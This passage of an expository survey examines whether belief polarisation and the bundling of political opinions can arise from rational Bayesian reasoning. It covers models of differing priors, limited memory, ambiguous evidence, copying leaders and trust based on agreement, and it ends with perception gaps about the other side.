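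In the simplest case the critics are right. People who agree on how likely the evidence is under each possibility must move in the same direction, as Ruth and Tom did when they heard about the neighbouring town's bypass. People can move in opposite directions when they disagree about something else that affects what the evidence means. Jern and colleagues imagine Smith and Jones leaving an unfinished chess game in a faculty lounge. Alice and Bob both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white, so he concludes that Jones is.

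Not every further belief has this effect. Jern and colleagues examined eight simple ways of linking a hypothesis, some evidence and at most one other factor. In five of them, there is either no other factor or one that bears on the evidence only through the hypothesis, and people must shift their beliefs in the same direction. In the other three, the other factor has its own route to the evidence, as the colour of Smith's pieces does, and people can move either apart or towards each other from opposite sides. So anyone who thinks that one piece of evidence can rationally bring two opponents closer must accept that, with different priors, it could drive them apart.

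Jern and colleagues then returned to the classic 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Supporters became more convinced that it deters crime, and opponents became less convinced. Psychologists usually cite this result as a plain case of bias.

Suppose, though, that each participant thought most experts were on the other side. Suppose they also expected studies to be right 90% of the time when the experts are right but only half the time when the experts are wrong, because researchers' expectations influence their results. Two studies that contradict each other are then evidence that the experts are wrong. A supporter who starts out 80% confident in the claim, and thinks it 80% likely that most experts disagree with them, should become about 88%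 confident. An opponent with mirror-image beliefs should fall from 20% to about 12%.

The reconstruction doesn't fit every result. Supporters who read the favourable study first became slightly more convinced after the unfavourable one, when the reconstruction predicts they would become less convinced. Lord and colleagues published no measure of variation, so this may have been chance. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the participants reasoned in this way, only that the results don't rule it out.

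To partly control what people assumed, Jern and colleagues ran an experiment with 417 people online. Participants saw a chart of how often each of four diseases, two in each of two classes, had occurred among 1,000 patients with the same symptoms. They judged which class a new patient's disease belonged to, then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, one result pointed to the most common disease in the likelier class and the other to the rarest disease in the other class. The results can't both be right, and the one pointing to the rare disease is probably wrong, so participants should have become more confident in their first judgement. In an illustration Jern and colleagues give, a doctor's confidence that the disease belongs to a particular class rises from 65% to 82%, while the same two tests lower the confidence of a colleague with the opposite chart in mind from 35% to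 18%.

When participants were reminded, through a question, that the tests couldn't both be accurate, 43% became surer, compared with 22% in a control group whose tests contained no such clue. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less sure (40%). Participants' priors changed how they read identical evidence, in the direction that Bayes' rule requires, but a large share of them didn't follow the rule.

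Jern and colleagues also assigned random probabilities to their three networks, 20,000 times with each of two sampling methods, and beliefs moved apart in 5% to 12% of cases. The effect therefore doesn't depend on carefully chosen probabilities, but these percentages don't measure how often real disputes take this form.

### Limited memory

Singer, Bramson and colleagues (2018), in *Rational social and political polarization*, point out that accounts resting on priors alone may need priors that are irrational, and don't explain why whole groups of people would share a prior. Their own model has no priors. It simulates 50 agents who discuss one yes-or-no question, such as a defendant's guilt, in a world that contains 500 reasons. Each reason supports one side with a fixed strength, and an agent's opinion is the sum of the reasons it holds. At each step, one randomly chosen agent shares one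 of its reasons with everybody, and no agent mishears or distrusts another.

But the agents can hold only seven reasons, so they must drop one when they receive an eighth. Singer and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which reason to drop, and also compared these with agents who never forget. They did this first when the agents had only each other's reasons, and then when each agent also received a random reason from outside at every step.

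| What an agent drops | Reasons from each other only | Reasons from outside as well |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All share the same reasons after about 61,000 steps | The same after about 370 steps |
| A random reason | The same after about 3,600 steps | Opinions wander, without forming camps |
| The weakest reason | The same after about 800 steps | The same after about 140 steps |
| The weakest reason against the side that its reasons favour overall | Two lasting camps in about 95% of runs | Two lasting camps in all 1,000 runs |

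Agents that Singer and colleagues call coherence-minded split into camps that move apart while each becomes more united. Extra information makes the split worse. When new reasons arrived from outside, the smaller camp contained at least a fifth of the agents in 92% of runs, compared with 71% of the polarised runs without outside reasons.

Singer and colleagues defend dropping contrary reasons against the charge that it is the bias psychologists complain about. They reply that their agents weigh a new reason in full before they drop anything, so it can still change their minds. They also think that dropping the weakest reason, whichever side it supports, is worse. Suppose Ada can hold four reasons. She has two in favour of a claim, with strengths 6 and 7, and two against it, with strengths 6 and 8, so she leans against by 1. A new reason in favour, of strength 5, changes the totals to 18 for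 and 14 against. If she now drops the weakest reason overall, she loses the new one and goes back to rejecting a claim that she has just seen her evidence supports. If she drops the weakest reason against the claim instead, she keeps the right verdict.

Ada's view becomes too strong, though, when she drops the contrary reason of strength 6. She then has 18 for and 8 against, so she favours the claim by 10, while her full evidence supported it by 4. This inflation helps drive the camps apart. A careful person who knew that she regularly discarded contrary reasons would allow for the inflation, but the agents can't.

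Kopecky raises three other objections. People who could remember only seven relevant points could hardly hold a meaningful discussion. The psychological findings that inspired the number concern short-term memory, such as holding a phone number in mind for half a minute, and not what people learn over years. And real debaters can take notes. Singer and colleagues have a partial answer to the first objection, because their simulated agents still polarised when they could remember much more. With 100 reasons in the world and agents able to remember 50 of them, 68% of runs polarised without outside information and 82% with it. Agents also polarised under a milder bias, in which they counted reasons for their own side as twice as important when deciding what to forget. The figures were then 49% without outside information and 84% with it.

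The objection that people can take notes is harder to answer, because polarisation disappears when agents in the model remember everything. The model is a poor fit for a jury, which has a transcript and a few days of evidence, but a better one for someone relying on thirty years of half-remembered news.

### Ambiguous evidence

Anna and Ben could not tell beforehand which of them would end up believing the claim. Both thought a favourable first report exactly as likely as an unfavourable one, and an unfavourable one would have lowered Anna's probability to 0.26 and raised Ben's to 0.74. In standard Bayesian reasoning, your present probability must always equal the average of the probabilities you might hold later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. If you expect tomorrow's evidence to raise your confidence on balance, you should raise it today.

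Dorst (2023) observes in *Rational Polarization* that people break this rule constantly. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. He had no opinion on whether a certain distinction in the philosophy of language was legitimate, but most students at Oxford accepted it and most at Harvard didn't. Cohen could therefore predict which opinion each choice would lead to, although the choice was no evidence about the distinction. The models described so far, in which people start with different priors or sources, don't cover such cases. Either Cohen's kind of shift is irrational or the standard picture of rationality is too narrow. Dorst thinks the picture is too narrow because it leaves out ambiguous evidence, which a reasonable person can't be sure how to read.

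The example is a word puzzle. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Haley gets letters and blanks that can be completed to make a word, such as P_A_ET. If it lands tails, she gets a string that can't. She has seven seconds to find a word. If she finds "planet", she knows that the coin landed heads. If she finds nothing, she doesn't know what to conclude, because she may have missed an obvious word.

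Suppose she finds the word half the time when there is one. Then a quarter of puzzles have a word that she finds, a quarter have a word that she misses, and half have none. On the standard account, failing to find a word should always lower her confidence in heads, meaning that there is a word, to 1/3. Her average confidence afterwards is (1/4 × 1) + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2, the same as before she searched.

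Dorst supposes that she also has a faint sense of whether the string looks like a word. If there is a word and she misses it, her confidence in heads should be 2/3. If there is no word, it should be 1/3. But she can't be certain which of these her evidence supports. This way of updating is never less accurate than the standard one and is sometimes more accurate. Her average confidence in heads is now (1/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1/3), or about 0.58, because she moves further towards heads when the coin lands heads than she moves towards tails when it lands tails. Thomas, who gets the solvable strings on tails, drifts towards tails.

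Dorst tested this on people who each saw puzzles for four coin tosses. Those who got solvable strings when the coin landed heads ended with an average confidence in heads of 57.7%, and those who got them when it landed tails ended at 36.3%. Reacting too little to weak evidence could also produce a gap like this, so Dorst had other participants see marbles drawn from urns, where one colour settled the question and the other was weak evidence but easy to interpret. They split too, but the gap was larger with the word puzzles, by between 7 and 23 points on a 95% confidence interval.

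The experiment shows that such puzzles polarise people, but not that the people were right to change their opinions as they did. A defender of the standard account can argue that participants who found no word should have lowered their confidence further, and that their split was a collective mistake. Whether that is correct depends on whether a rational person can be unsure what rationality requires. Dorst thinks this is possible, but standard Bayesian models assume it isn't.

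Dorst concedes a drawback. On one puzzle, Haley's opinion drifts only on average, whereas Cohen's case called for a confident prediction. A long enough series of puzzles allows one, because it can make Haley almost certain that most of the coins landed heads. But she starts out only 50% confident of that claim. If she is 90% sure that she will end up 90% sure of it, she must expect her final opinion to be much less reliable than it will feel. Dorst therefore relaxes the standard. An update counts as rational if Haley expects it to make her more accurate about the question she cares about, even if she forgets other things, such as the letters of each puzzle. Each step then passes the test, but the whole series still misleads her. Someone who thinks that a rational person should look further ahead than the next step will reject this looser standard.

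Dorst suggests that people may come to disagree about politics because they learn to notice different evidence. Dorst went to a liberal university and became quicker to notice evidence against the claim that guns increase safety. A friend who stayed in a conservative town became quicker to notice evidence for it. They can agree about any particular shooting or act of self-defence, but neither can recall all the cases that shaped their overall view, so they can't resolve their disagreement by talking.

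### Arguments and linked questions

Kopecky's simulation involves no forgetting or ambiguity. The debaters take turns adding valid arguments, each with premises and a conclusion, to a public debate. After each argument, everyone must keep their beliefs consistent with it.

A valid argument shows that some beliefs can't all be true, but not which one to give up. Suppose someone in Aldery argues that new roads attract new traffic, the bypass is a new road, and so the bypass will fill up. Two residents accept both premises but expect the bypass to stay clear, so each has to change something. One might now expect it to fill up. The other, who is surer that it will stay clear, might decide that new roads don't always attract traffic. Both have responded to the argument, and they now disagree more than they did before.

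Kopecky's debaters polarise more when they use arguments to fortify their own position, and less when they argue from premises the other side already accepts. Neither way of arguing breaks any rule of logic, so the people of Aldery can draw some practical advice from the result.

*Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) finds a similar effect in probabilities. In earlier models, like the story of Anna and Ben, people move apart on one question because they differ over a side question, such as whether a source is sound. Danenberg shows that ordinary Bayesians can move apart on every question at once. The main example has two issues, the economy and immigration, and the best policy on each is either liberal or conservative. One person, L, leans liberal, and another, H, leans conservative. They then learn that the same side is right on both issues, but not which side.

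| Best policies | L before | L after | H before | H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal on both issues | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Conservative on both issues | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Liberal on one, conservative on the other | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The news raised L's probability that the liberal policy is best from 5/8 to 3/4 on both the economy and immigration. It lowered H's from 3/8 to 1/4 on both, although it contained no evidence favouring either side.

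More evidence of the same kind doesn't resolve the disagreement. Danenberg proves that a Bayesian who receives endless signals eventually rules out every possibility the signals can distinguish from the truth, but keeps their original odds between those that remain. Anna and Ben stop at 0.9 and 0.1 because their reports can't distinguish a true claim reported by a sound source from a false claim reported by a slanted one.

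Only some evidence can cause a lasting split like that between L and H. With two questions, the evidence must leave the extreme answers to each question open while ruling out some combinations. It must not point clearly towards one side overall, and it can't consistently pair a high answer on one question with a low answer on the other. When each question has only two answers, the news that L and H received is the only kind that qualifies. Because evidence that clearly favours one side can't keep them apart, balanced coverage may sometimes prolong a dispute, as Danenberg notes. American tobacco companies used broadcasters' duty to be balanced to keep the argument over smoking alive.

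Danenberg also identifies kinds of polarisation that can't happen between Bayesians who see the same evidence and agree on how likely that evidence is under each possibility.

| What has to move apart | After one piece of evidence | After endless evidence of one kind |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about each question taken separately | Possible | Possible |
| Also beliefs such as "the conservative policy is best on both" | Possible | Impossible |
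| Also beliefs such as "the conservative policy is best on at least one" | Impossible | Impossible |

The example of L and H shows why the second row fails in the long run. L became surer of the liberal answer on each issue, yet L's probability that the conservative policy is best on *both* issues doubled, from 1/8 to 1/4. Unlimited evidence can only rule out possibilities, without changing the relative odds of those that remain. If "conservative on both" survives, everyone's probability for it rises, and if it is ruled out, everyone's falls to zero, so L and H can't move in opposite directions on it.

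The last row follows from a short argument. Evidence makes a possibility more probable for someone exactly when the evidence is more likely under that possibility than the person expected overall. For L and H to polarise in this strongest sense, "liberal on both" would have to become more probable for L and less probable for H, so L must have found the evidence less likely overall than H did. But "conservative on both" would have to become more probable for H and less probable for L, so L must also have found the evidence more likely overall than H did, which is a contradiction. A survey that found people moving apart on combinations of questions, as well as on each question, would therefore be harder to reconcile with rational updating.

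### What the models can and can't establish

A critic could accept every calculation above and still object that the models show what careful reasoners could do, while many people in Brackwell don't reason carefully. Real people forget, skim and want their own side to win. The experiments partly support this objection, because many of Jern and colleagues' participants ignored Bayes' rule, and Andreoni and Mylovanov's participants disagreed when they had the means to agree.

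One possible case is enough to refute the argument that two people who saw the same evidence and moved apart can't both be rational. Someone who says that Brackwell's camps really are reasoning well needs evidence about Brackwell, and the models suggest what to collect. A researcher can ask people how far they trust a source before showing them its reports, then check whether the answers predict who moves which way. Giving people a written list of the reasons on both sides should shrink the split if it comes from forgetting, but make little difference if it comes from loyalty.

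The other objection is that good reasoning is supposed to lead to the truth, but in Anna and Ben's case it leads one of them away from it. If the claim is false and the source slanted, Anna ends up nine-tenths sure of a falsehood without making an error. A jury can also reason well and convict on a perfect forgery, but it has no way of spotting the forgery, whereas Anna may never have examined her 0.9. In *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, Begby (2022) argues that belief polarisation need not reflect irrationality in any individual, but that the echo chambers it can help to produce are often bad for the reasoning of the group as a whole. A group can need better ways of sharing evidence even if none of its members is to blame.

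Anna and Ben could also try to resolve their disagreement themselves by testing the source on questions whose answers they both already know. A sound source is four times as likely as a slanted one to get such a question right. Suppose a long run of favourable reports has lowered Ben's probability for the claim to 0.1. One correct answer from the source would raise it to 0.31 and a second to 0.64, so he would then agree with Anna that the claim is probably true. Two wrong answers would lower Anna's probability from 0.9 to 0.36. The test works only if they agree on which answers are settled, and it fails if each of them judges the source by how well it matches their own opinions on other subjects.

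## Why opinions on unrelated questions go together

When people judge each other by their opinions on other subjects, a disagreement on one question can spread to the next. In some countries, opinions on very different questions go together. An American who wants abortion to be legal is more likely than other Americans to want stricter gun control and a higher minimum wage, though the moral status of a fetus has little to do with how higher wages affect employment. Some philosophers think this kind of issue alignment shows that people on both sides have reasoned badly. Others argue that people who reason carefully could also end up with aligned opinions.

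### How strongly the answers go together

Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, lists nine political claims that seem to have no bearing on each other, and reports a survey in which 406 online participants rated how far they agreed with each. Some of the correlations were:

| Pair of claims | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Illegal immigration is a serious problem / the government should tighten gun control | −0.39 |
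| The minimum wage should rise / the police unfairly target African Americans | 0.44 |
| Taxing carbon is a good idea / same-sex couples should be able to marry | 0.38 |
| Abortion is usually wrong / same-sex couples should be able to marry | −0.54 |

A negative correlation means that people who accept one claim tend to reject the other. For comparison, Joshi notes that height and weight correlate at about 0.4 among male students. With a correlation of 0.4, one answer accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the other, so many participants must have mixed answers from the two sides.

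Perhaps a deeper principle connects the questions. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, describe the cognitive scientist George Lakoff's view that American conservatives picture the government as a strict father and progressives picture it as a nurturing parent. Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, considers other principles and finds that each fails somewhere. A belief in small government doesn't fit a ban on abortion. Religion might explain views on abortion and marriage, but hardly views on climate change. Defending the weak doesn't separate the two sides on abortion, because both claim to be doing it.

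No single principle seems to explain the whole package of opinions, but one principle may well explain parts of it. Someone who cares a great deal about equality has a reason to favour both a higher minimum wage and affirmative action. The comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues showed that the United States is unusual in having the full package, whereas a link based on logic or human psychology should appear in most countries.

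### The case that packages are a sign of irrationality

In *Why people are irrational about politics*, Huemer calls two beliefs logically unrelated if the truth of either would not be evidence for or against the other. If people formed their political beliefs only by thinking about the evidence, unrelated beliefs should not correlate. Some correlations are even the opposite of what we would expect from reasoning. Someone who thinks that animals have rights has some reason to think that fetuses do too, since both can feel and neither is intelligent, yet Huemer observes that people who hold one of these views are less likely to hold the other.

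Differences in how good people are at finding the truth can innocently explain why one group holds a package of opinions but, as Huemer points out, not why a second group holds the opposite package. If it is true both that affirmative action is just and that abortion is permissible, people who are generally good at finding the truth will tend to believe both. People who are bad at it should be scattered over all the possible combinations of answers, not gathered around the one that is wrong on every question.

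Joshi explains this step with a physics quiz. Physicists would mostly agree on the right answers, and everyone else would guess. With nine yes-or-no questions, a guesser would get all nine wrong on average only once in 512 attempts. So if a second large group gave exactly the opposite answers to the physicists, its members would have to be less accurate than guessers, or what Joshi calls anti-reliable.

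A single mistake can make many answers wrong, as when an engineer with the wrong figure for the moon's gravity gets every calculation about a landing wrong. But those calculations are related, and Joshi argues that the nine political claims are not, so no realistic way of forming beliefs would lead someone to the wrong answer on abortion, carbon taxes and policing alike. A partisan who holds the whole package therefore can't easily maintain that one side is right about everything, and should become less confident. Joshi suspects that such people have absorbed their views from those around them or have seen a one-sided selection of the evidence.

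How much less confident a partisan should be depends on how wrong they must think the other side is. Joshi concedes that there is hardly any pressure to moderate if partisans think their opponents are only slightly worse than guessers. But Joshi believes American partisans assume their opponents are much worse than that, and cites a 2003 study by Cohen in which participants' attitudes to a policy depended almost entirely on their party's position, whatever the policy contained. The participants denied that their party had influenced them, although they thought parties influenced other people.

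### Hedden's coin tosses

Hedden replies that the other side need not be anti-reliable in general. Liberals and conservatives agree on countless matters, including that slavery should be illegal and that the state can require driving licences. These questions are no longer political issues because both sides agree on them. Other questions remain political because the two sides disagree, so a group can be wrong on all of those while being right about most things.

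We still need to explain why the people who are wrong would agree with each other. Hedden explains this with a model in which some people think for themselves and the rest each pick a leader at random and copy all of that leader's answers. Everyone who thinks independently has the same chance, above one half, of being right on each question. Whether one of them is right on a question doesn't depend on whether the others are right, or on how that person did on other questions.

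If there are *n* questions and the chance of being right on each is *p*, the probability of any particular set of answers with *m* right is:

pᵐ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

With seven questions and a 0.6 chance of being right on each, this gives:

| Set of answers | Probability for one person | Expected number among 10,000 independent thinkers |
|---|---|---|
| All seven right | 0.028 | 280 |
| A particular set with one error | 0.019 | 187 |
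| A particular set with two errors | 0.012 | 124 |
| All seven wrong | 0.0016 | 16 |

The completely correct set of opinions is the most common one, although 97% of people make at least one mistake. Hedden infers that if a survey finds several clusters, one consists of independent thinkers whose opinions centre on the truth, and each of the others consists of people who have copied a leader. So people who learn that they are at the centre of one of two clusters should raise their confidence that they are right about everything from 0.028 to about 0.5.

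Their confidence in each disputed answer should nevertheless fall, from 0.6 to about 0.5. The two changes are compatible because, if the clusters disagree on all seven questions and one of them is entirely right, each member is either right about all seven or wrong about all seven. Hedden allows that good evidence on a particular question, such as what minimum wages do to employment, can justify more than 0.5. Without such evidence, though, Hedden's defence of partisans still implies that they should moderate their view on each disputed question, much as Joshi recommends.

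The rise to 0.5 depends on one of the two visible clusters being the one around the truth, which the model's numbers make unlikely for large camps. Suppose 4,000 of Aldery's 10,000 adults copy one leader and the other 6,000 think for themselves. Only about 168 of the 6,000 will answer all seven questions correctly. They will hardly stand out from the groups of about 112 who share a set of answers with one error, whereas the 4,000 would be easy to detect in a survey. For a fifth of independent thinkers to be right on all seven questions, each would need a 0.8 chance of being right on each question.

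Two large camps are therefore probably both made up of followers. If their leaders are equally competent and gave opposite answers to all seven questions, each leader has an even chance of being right on any one question and a 1 in 128 (0.008) chance of being right on all seven. That is lower than the 0.028 chance that each member started with. Hedden accepts that the cluster around the truth need not be large or prominent, and that the model does not imply that either American party is right about everything.

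The independent thinkers don't explain issue alignment either. Their success on one question is unrelated to their success on another, so their answers don't correlate. The correlation comes from the followers. If 30% of the town copies a leader who is wrong about both the road and the pool, the correlation between answers to those two questions rises from 0 to about 0.31. So in this model, a strong correlation is a sign of copying, as Joshi suspected.

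Hedden's other assumptions are also open to question:

* **Independent judgement:** People who read the same newspaper can make the same mistake. If a misleading report lowers everyone's chance on just one of the seven questions from 0.6 to 0.4, the most common set of answers contains an error (0.028 against 0.019 for the completely correct set).
* **Competence above one half:** Hedden's point about selection counts against this one. If the camps settle the easy questions and go on arguing about the rest, the disputed questions are the ones on which people are least likely to do better than chance.
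* **One leader for everything:** People may follow their doctor on vaccines and their trade union on wages, which would weaken the packages. Hedden considers partial copying, and says that the argument needs only a good number of independent thinkers who do better than chance.

Hedden also suggests that people can look inward to find out whether they copied their views. But Cohen's participants denied an influence that the experiment had shown, which is a reason to doubt that this works.

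The model is a counterexample to one step of the argument against partisans, because it contains two opposed packages of opinions even though nobody in it tends towards falsehood. Followers are right as often as anyone else because the leaders they copy are. But copying makes the majority less likely to be right. If 10,000 people think independently and each has a 0.6 chance of being right, the majority is almost certain to be right. Once more than a sixth of them copy the same leader, the majority is right only when the leader is, which is 60% of the time.

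### Distrust that spreads from one question to another

Copying at random is an odd way to choose whom to believe. Dellsén, in *Interthematic Polarization*, argues that agreement on one question is a good reason to trust someone more on another, even if the questions are unrelated. Suppose Ruth and Tom disagree about the bypass, and Tom then tells her that the proposed swimming pool would lose money. According to Dellsén, Ruth can reason as follows:

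1. My belief about the bypass is true, so Tom's contrary belief is false.
2. Tom's false belief comes from faulty reasoning, misleading evidence or both.
3. (a) If Tom reasons badly about the bypass, that is some reason to think he reasons badly about the pool. (b) If Tom's evidence about the bypass is misleading, that is some reason to think his evidence about the pool is misleading.
4. So there is some reason to think that Tom's view of the pool rests on faulty reasoning or misleading evidence.
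5. So, other things being equal, I should trust Tom's word about the pool less.

She can't reason this way about a neighbour who agrees with her about the bypass, so she will trust that neighbour more. If many people do the same, opinions on the bypass and the pool will become correlated.

One objection to the first premise is that Ruth should doubt her belief once she learns that Tom disagrees. Dellsén replies that even the strictest view of disagreement requires two people to reach the same opinion only if they are exact equals, which is rare. Most people hardly change their opinions when others disagree, and if Tom doesn't change his, Ruth has grounds for thinking that he isn't her equal.

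The third premise sometimes fails, since someone who makes mistakes in advanced mathematics may be an excellent judge of other people's motives. Part (b) is strongest when the same sources cover both subjects. A person with misleading evidence about climate change may well have misleading evidence about vaccines, but probably not about their own bank balance. Dellsén adds that a habit of trusting bad sources can distort someone's beliefs about several subjects even when the sources differ.

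The argument shows only that there is "some reason", and an example shows how strong that reason might be. Suppose Ruth has no view about the pool and is 90% sure about the bypass. She thinks that half her neighbours are careful people who get 80% of such questions right, and that the other half guess. Tom, who disagrees with her about the bypass, says the pool would lose money, and a neighbour who agrees with her about the bypass says it would pay for itself. By Bayes' rule, Ruth should now put the chance that it will pay for itself at 58%. If both had agreed with her about the bypass, their reports would have cancelled out and left her at 50%. The shift is small, but such shifts can add up over the many conversations in a town.

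Dellsén uses this argument to answer Joshi. The other side can be wrong on many unrelated questions because its members keep receiving misleading evidence, which requires no strange psychological mechanism. Ruth also doesn't have to believe that people who agree with her are always right. In the same way, someone can reasonably rely every day on a weather forecaster who is right 90% of the time, while knowing that some forecasts will be wrong.

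These replies show that leaning towards one's own side can be reasonable. They don't justify near-certainty about a whole package of opinions, which is what Joshi mainly criticised. Ruth would also make the same calculation if she were wrong about the bypass.

The same reasoning suggests another interpretation of Cohen's experiment. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) argues that people who care only about the truth may give more weight to their own party because they infer that its members are more likely to be right. Following a party would then be reasonable for an individual. Dellsén concludes that the fault lies with the community, which loses the chance to learn from the other side, and that remedies should therefore focus on institutions such as the media.

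### When unequal treatment of evidence is reasonable

Ruth's unequal trust affects whom she believes, what she reads and how critically she reads it. Psychologists usually treat the last two effects as biases, but Westfall argues in *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous* that they can be good practice for people with limited time.

If someone you know to be kind appears to do something cruel, it makes sense to look for another explanation. Doing the same whenever they are kind would waste time. By the same reasoning, a person should check a surprising study more closely than an expected one. They will then find more flaws in the evidence against their view, and they are right to discount it for those flaws. The philosopher Tom Kelly defended unequal scrutiny in this way, and Emily McWilliams objected that the flaws people never looked for in favourable studies should count against them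 too. Westfall answers that, by this standard, overlooking a subtle flaw makes a belief unjustified, so hardly anyone's beliefs would be justified.

The order in which people see evidence therefore matters. Two people who eventually see the same ten studies may disagree because each started with a different one and interpreted the others in light of it. Westfall accepts this as a drawback of having limited time.

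Westfall gives a similar defence of choosing one's sources. A student who learns about the causes of crime from professors is better informed for avoiding racist forums. But Westfall acknowledges choosing an example in which the reader already knows which source is better. The defence holds only if people's judgements about plausibility and credibility are justified, so Westfall doesn't think it covers believers in QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a cabal of satanic paedophiles, although in principle someone could reach those beliefs reasonably.

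Members of the opposing camp can defend their own habits in the same way. Westfall replies that in many cases they are mistaken, because their evidence doesn't support their judgements about whom to trust. When it does, Westfall thinks they are doing their best in unfortunate circumstances and need not become less confident. But Kelly thinks that people who learn how these habits have shaped their evidence should become less confident. Westfall's conclusions are about individuals, and don't settle whether a society of such people would do well or how often real people meet the conditions.

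Robert Talisse argued that like-minded people who talk mainly to each other become more confident than their evidence warrants, and that this happens on both sides. In *Was it Polarization or Propaganda?*, Nguyen (2021) replies that a group can agree and grow more confident without being irrational. Doctors agree about vaccines and are confident because their training gave them a reliable method. Scientists who reached the same conclusion by different routes should become more confident when they learn of each other's results.

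Moral support can also do good, because people whose society has taught them to distrust their own judgement may need sympathetic company to become properly confident. Someone who calls a like-minded group irrational therefore has to show that company, not evidence, raised the group's confidence, and that it rose too far. Centrists are open to the same suspicion as radicals, since they too can gather in like-minded groups and enjoy feeling superior to the dispute.

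Nguyen turns to *Network Propaganda*, a study by Yochai Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts of American media around the 2016 election, for a cause that is not the same on both sides. Outlets on both sides published false stories. In the network of left-wing and mainstream outlets, other outlets usually exposed the mistakes, while in the right-wing network false stories mostly circulated without correction. This is an example of the misleading evidence that Dellsén had in mind, because one set of outlets can mislead its audience on many unrelated subjects. It doesn't show that the audience was wrong about every question in the package, since some of them depend on values. Nguyen considers the evidence for this account better than the evidence for Talisse's, but still calls for more evidence.

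### Simulations of trust based on agreement

Knowing what one person may reasonably do doesn't tell us what happens when everybody does it. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) simulated groups of 2 to 20 scientists comparing two treatments. Treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works more often, but the scientists know only that it is either better or worse than A. In each round, those who favour B test it and everyone sees the results. Those who favour A learn nothing new from their own tests.

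The scientists trust each other's results less when their beliefs differ more. In one version, a scientist's confidence that a reported result really occurred is:

1 − (the smaller of 1 and d × m) × (1 − how probable the result seemed beforehand)

Here *d* is the difference between the two scientists' probabilities that B is better, and *m* sets how quickly mistrust grows with that difference. When *m* = 2, a scientist who thought a result was 75% likely becomes certain of it if it is reported by someone who fully agrees with them about B. If the two are 0.3 apart, the scientist's confidence rises only to 85%. If they are 0.5 or more apart, it stays at 75%, so the report has no effect.

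Without mistrust, the scientists always came to agree, usually on B. Across all the settings that O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half of the simulations ended with lasting camps, 40% with agreement on B and 10% with agreement on A. These shares depend on the settings chosen, and a single lasting dissenter counted as a camp. But more mistrust consistently led to more division and more scientists believing in the worse treatment, because the sceptics ignored the colleagues whose tests could have corrected them.

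Weatherall and O'Connor then gave the scientists two unrelated questions and had them measure how far apart their beliefs were across both. For example, with *m* = 2, two scientists who are 0.3 apart on the first question would still listen to each other if that were the only question. If they are also 0.4 apart on the second, the combined distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and they stop listening to each other on both. Beliefs about the two questions always correlated more strongly than when the scientists judged each question separately. The same happened with three questions, though usually less strongly.

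In another version, the scientists began divided on one question, and the new question tended to split them along the same line. Chance determined which side ended up with the true belief about the new question. Packages of opinions can therefore form with no shared ideology and no connection between the questions, though this doesn't show that American packages formed this way. At very high levels of mistrust, the scientists split into four camps, one for each combination of beliefs.

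Dellsén points out that these scientists distrust others about the same question on which they disagree, which is harder to defend than distrusting them about a different one. O'Connor and Weatherall call the rule justifiable but don't claim that it is rational for each individual. The harm it does also depends on everyone being honest, as they are in these simulations. If some people spread falsehoods deliberately, mistrust can protect the group. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest that a different rule could also help. If people based their trust on the question on which they agree most, each additional question would give them another chance to find common ground. Ruth and Tom might then trust each other about the bypass because they agree about the pool.

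Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, tested whether mistrust is needed. Their simulated people start undecided about one claim and receive evidence from the world, from their neighbours in a network, or from both. Some judge sources by plausibility, so when a source reports something they think unlikely, they become slightly more inclined to believe it but trust the source less. Others always assume that sources are right 66% of the time. Each person has a double who gets the same evidence from the world but never talks to anyone.

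| How people treat sources | Without communication | With communication |
|---|---|---|
| Always trust them equally | No polarisation | Some polarisation |
| Judge them by plausibility | Some polarisation | More polarisation |

A population counted as polarised if at least one person was almost certain that the claim was true and at least one was almost certain that it was false. Polarisation increased with the size of the network, both by this definition and when measured by the widest gap between people's beliefs. Accuracy did not systematically change with network size. Talking to others made people more accurate when the evidence from the world was good, but could make them less accurate when it was poor.

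So a group can divide even if nobody distrusts anybody. But the simulated people treat every report as independent, so they can count the same evidence again each time another neighbour passes it on. A careful reasoner would try to allow for this, so the simulations are weaker evidence about ideal reasoners than about ordinary ones. The simulations concern a single claim, but Hahn and colleagues suggest that judging sources by how plausible their claims seem could also explain why people who believe one conspiracy theory often believe others. Once a claim seems plausible, its source seems more reliable, which makes the source's other claims seem more plausible too.

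### The picture of the other side

In all these cases, trust depends on what people assume about those who disagree with them. Ruth assumed that half her neighbours were careful and half were guessers. Suppose she instead shared the view, common in Brackwell, that the second half say whatever suits their own interests and are right only 30% of the time. After hearing the same two reports about the pool, she would put the chance that it will pay at 69% instead of 58%.

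Ruth would now expect Tom to be right about the pool only 44% of the time, so when he says that it would lose money, she should become slightly more confident that it would make money. If the people she disagrees with are in fact no worse than guessers, her arithmetic is still correct, but she is treating whatever Tom says as evidence for the opposite because of a false belief about them.

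## What people get wrong about the other side's views

Surveys can measure false beliefs about opponents, such as Ruth's. A researcher asks people on one side whether they agree with a statement, then asks the other side to estimate how many of them do. The difference between the two figures is called a perception gap. When people overestimate how far apart the two sides are, the gap is a case of false polarisation.

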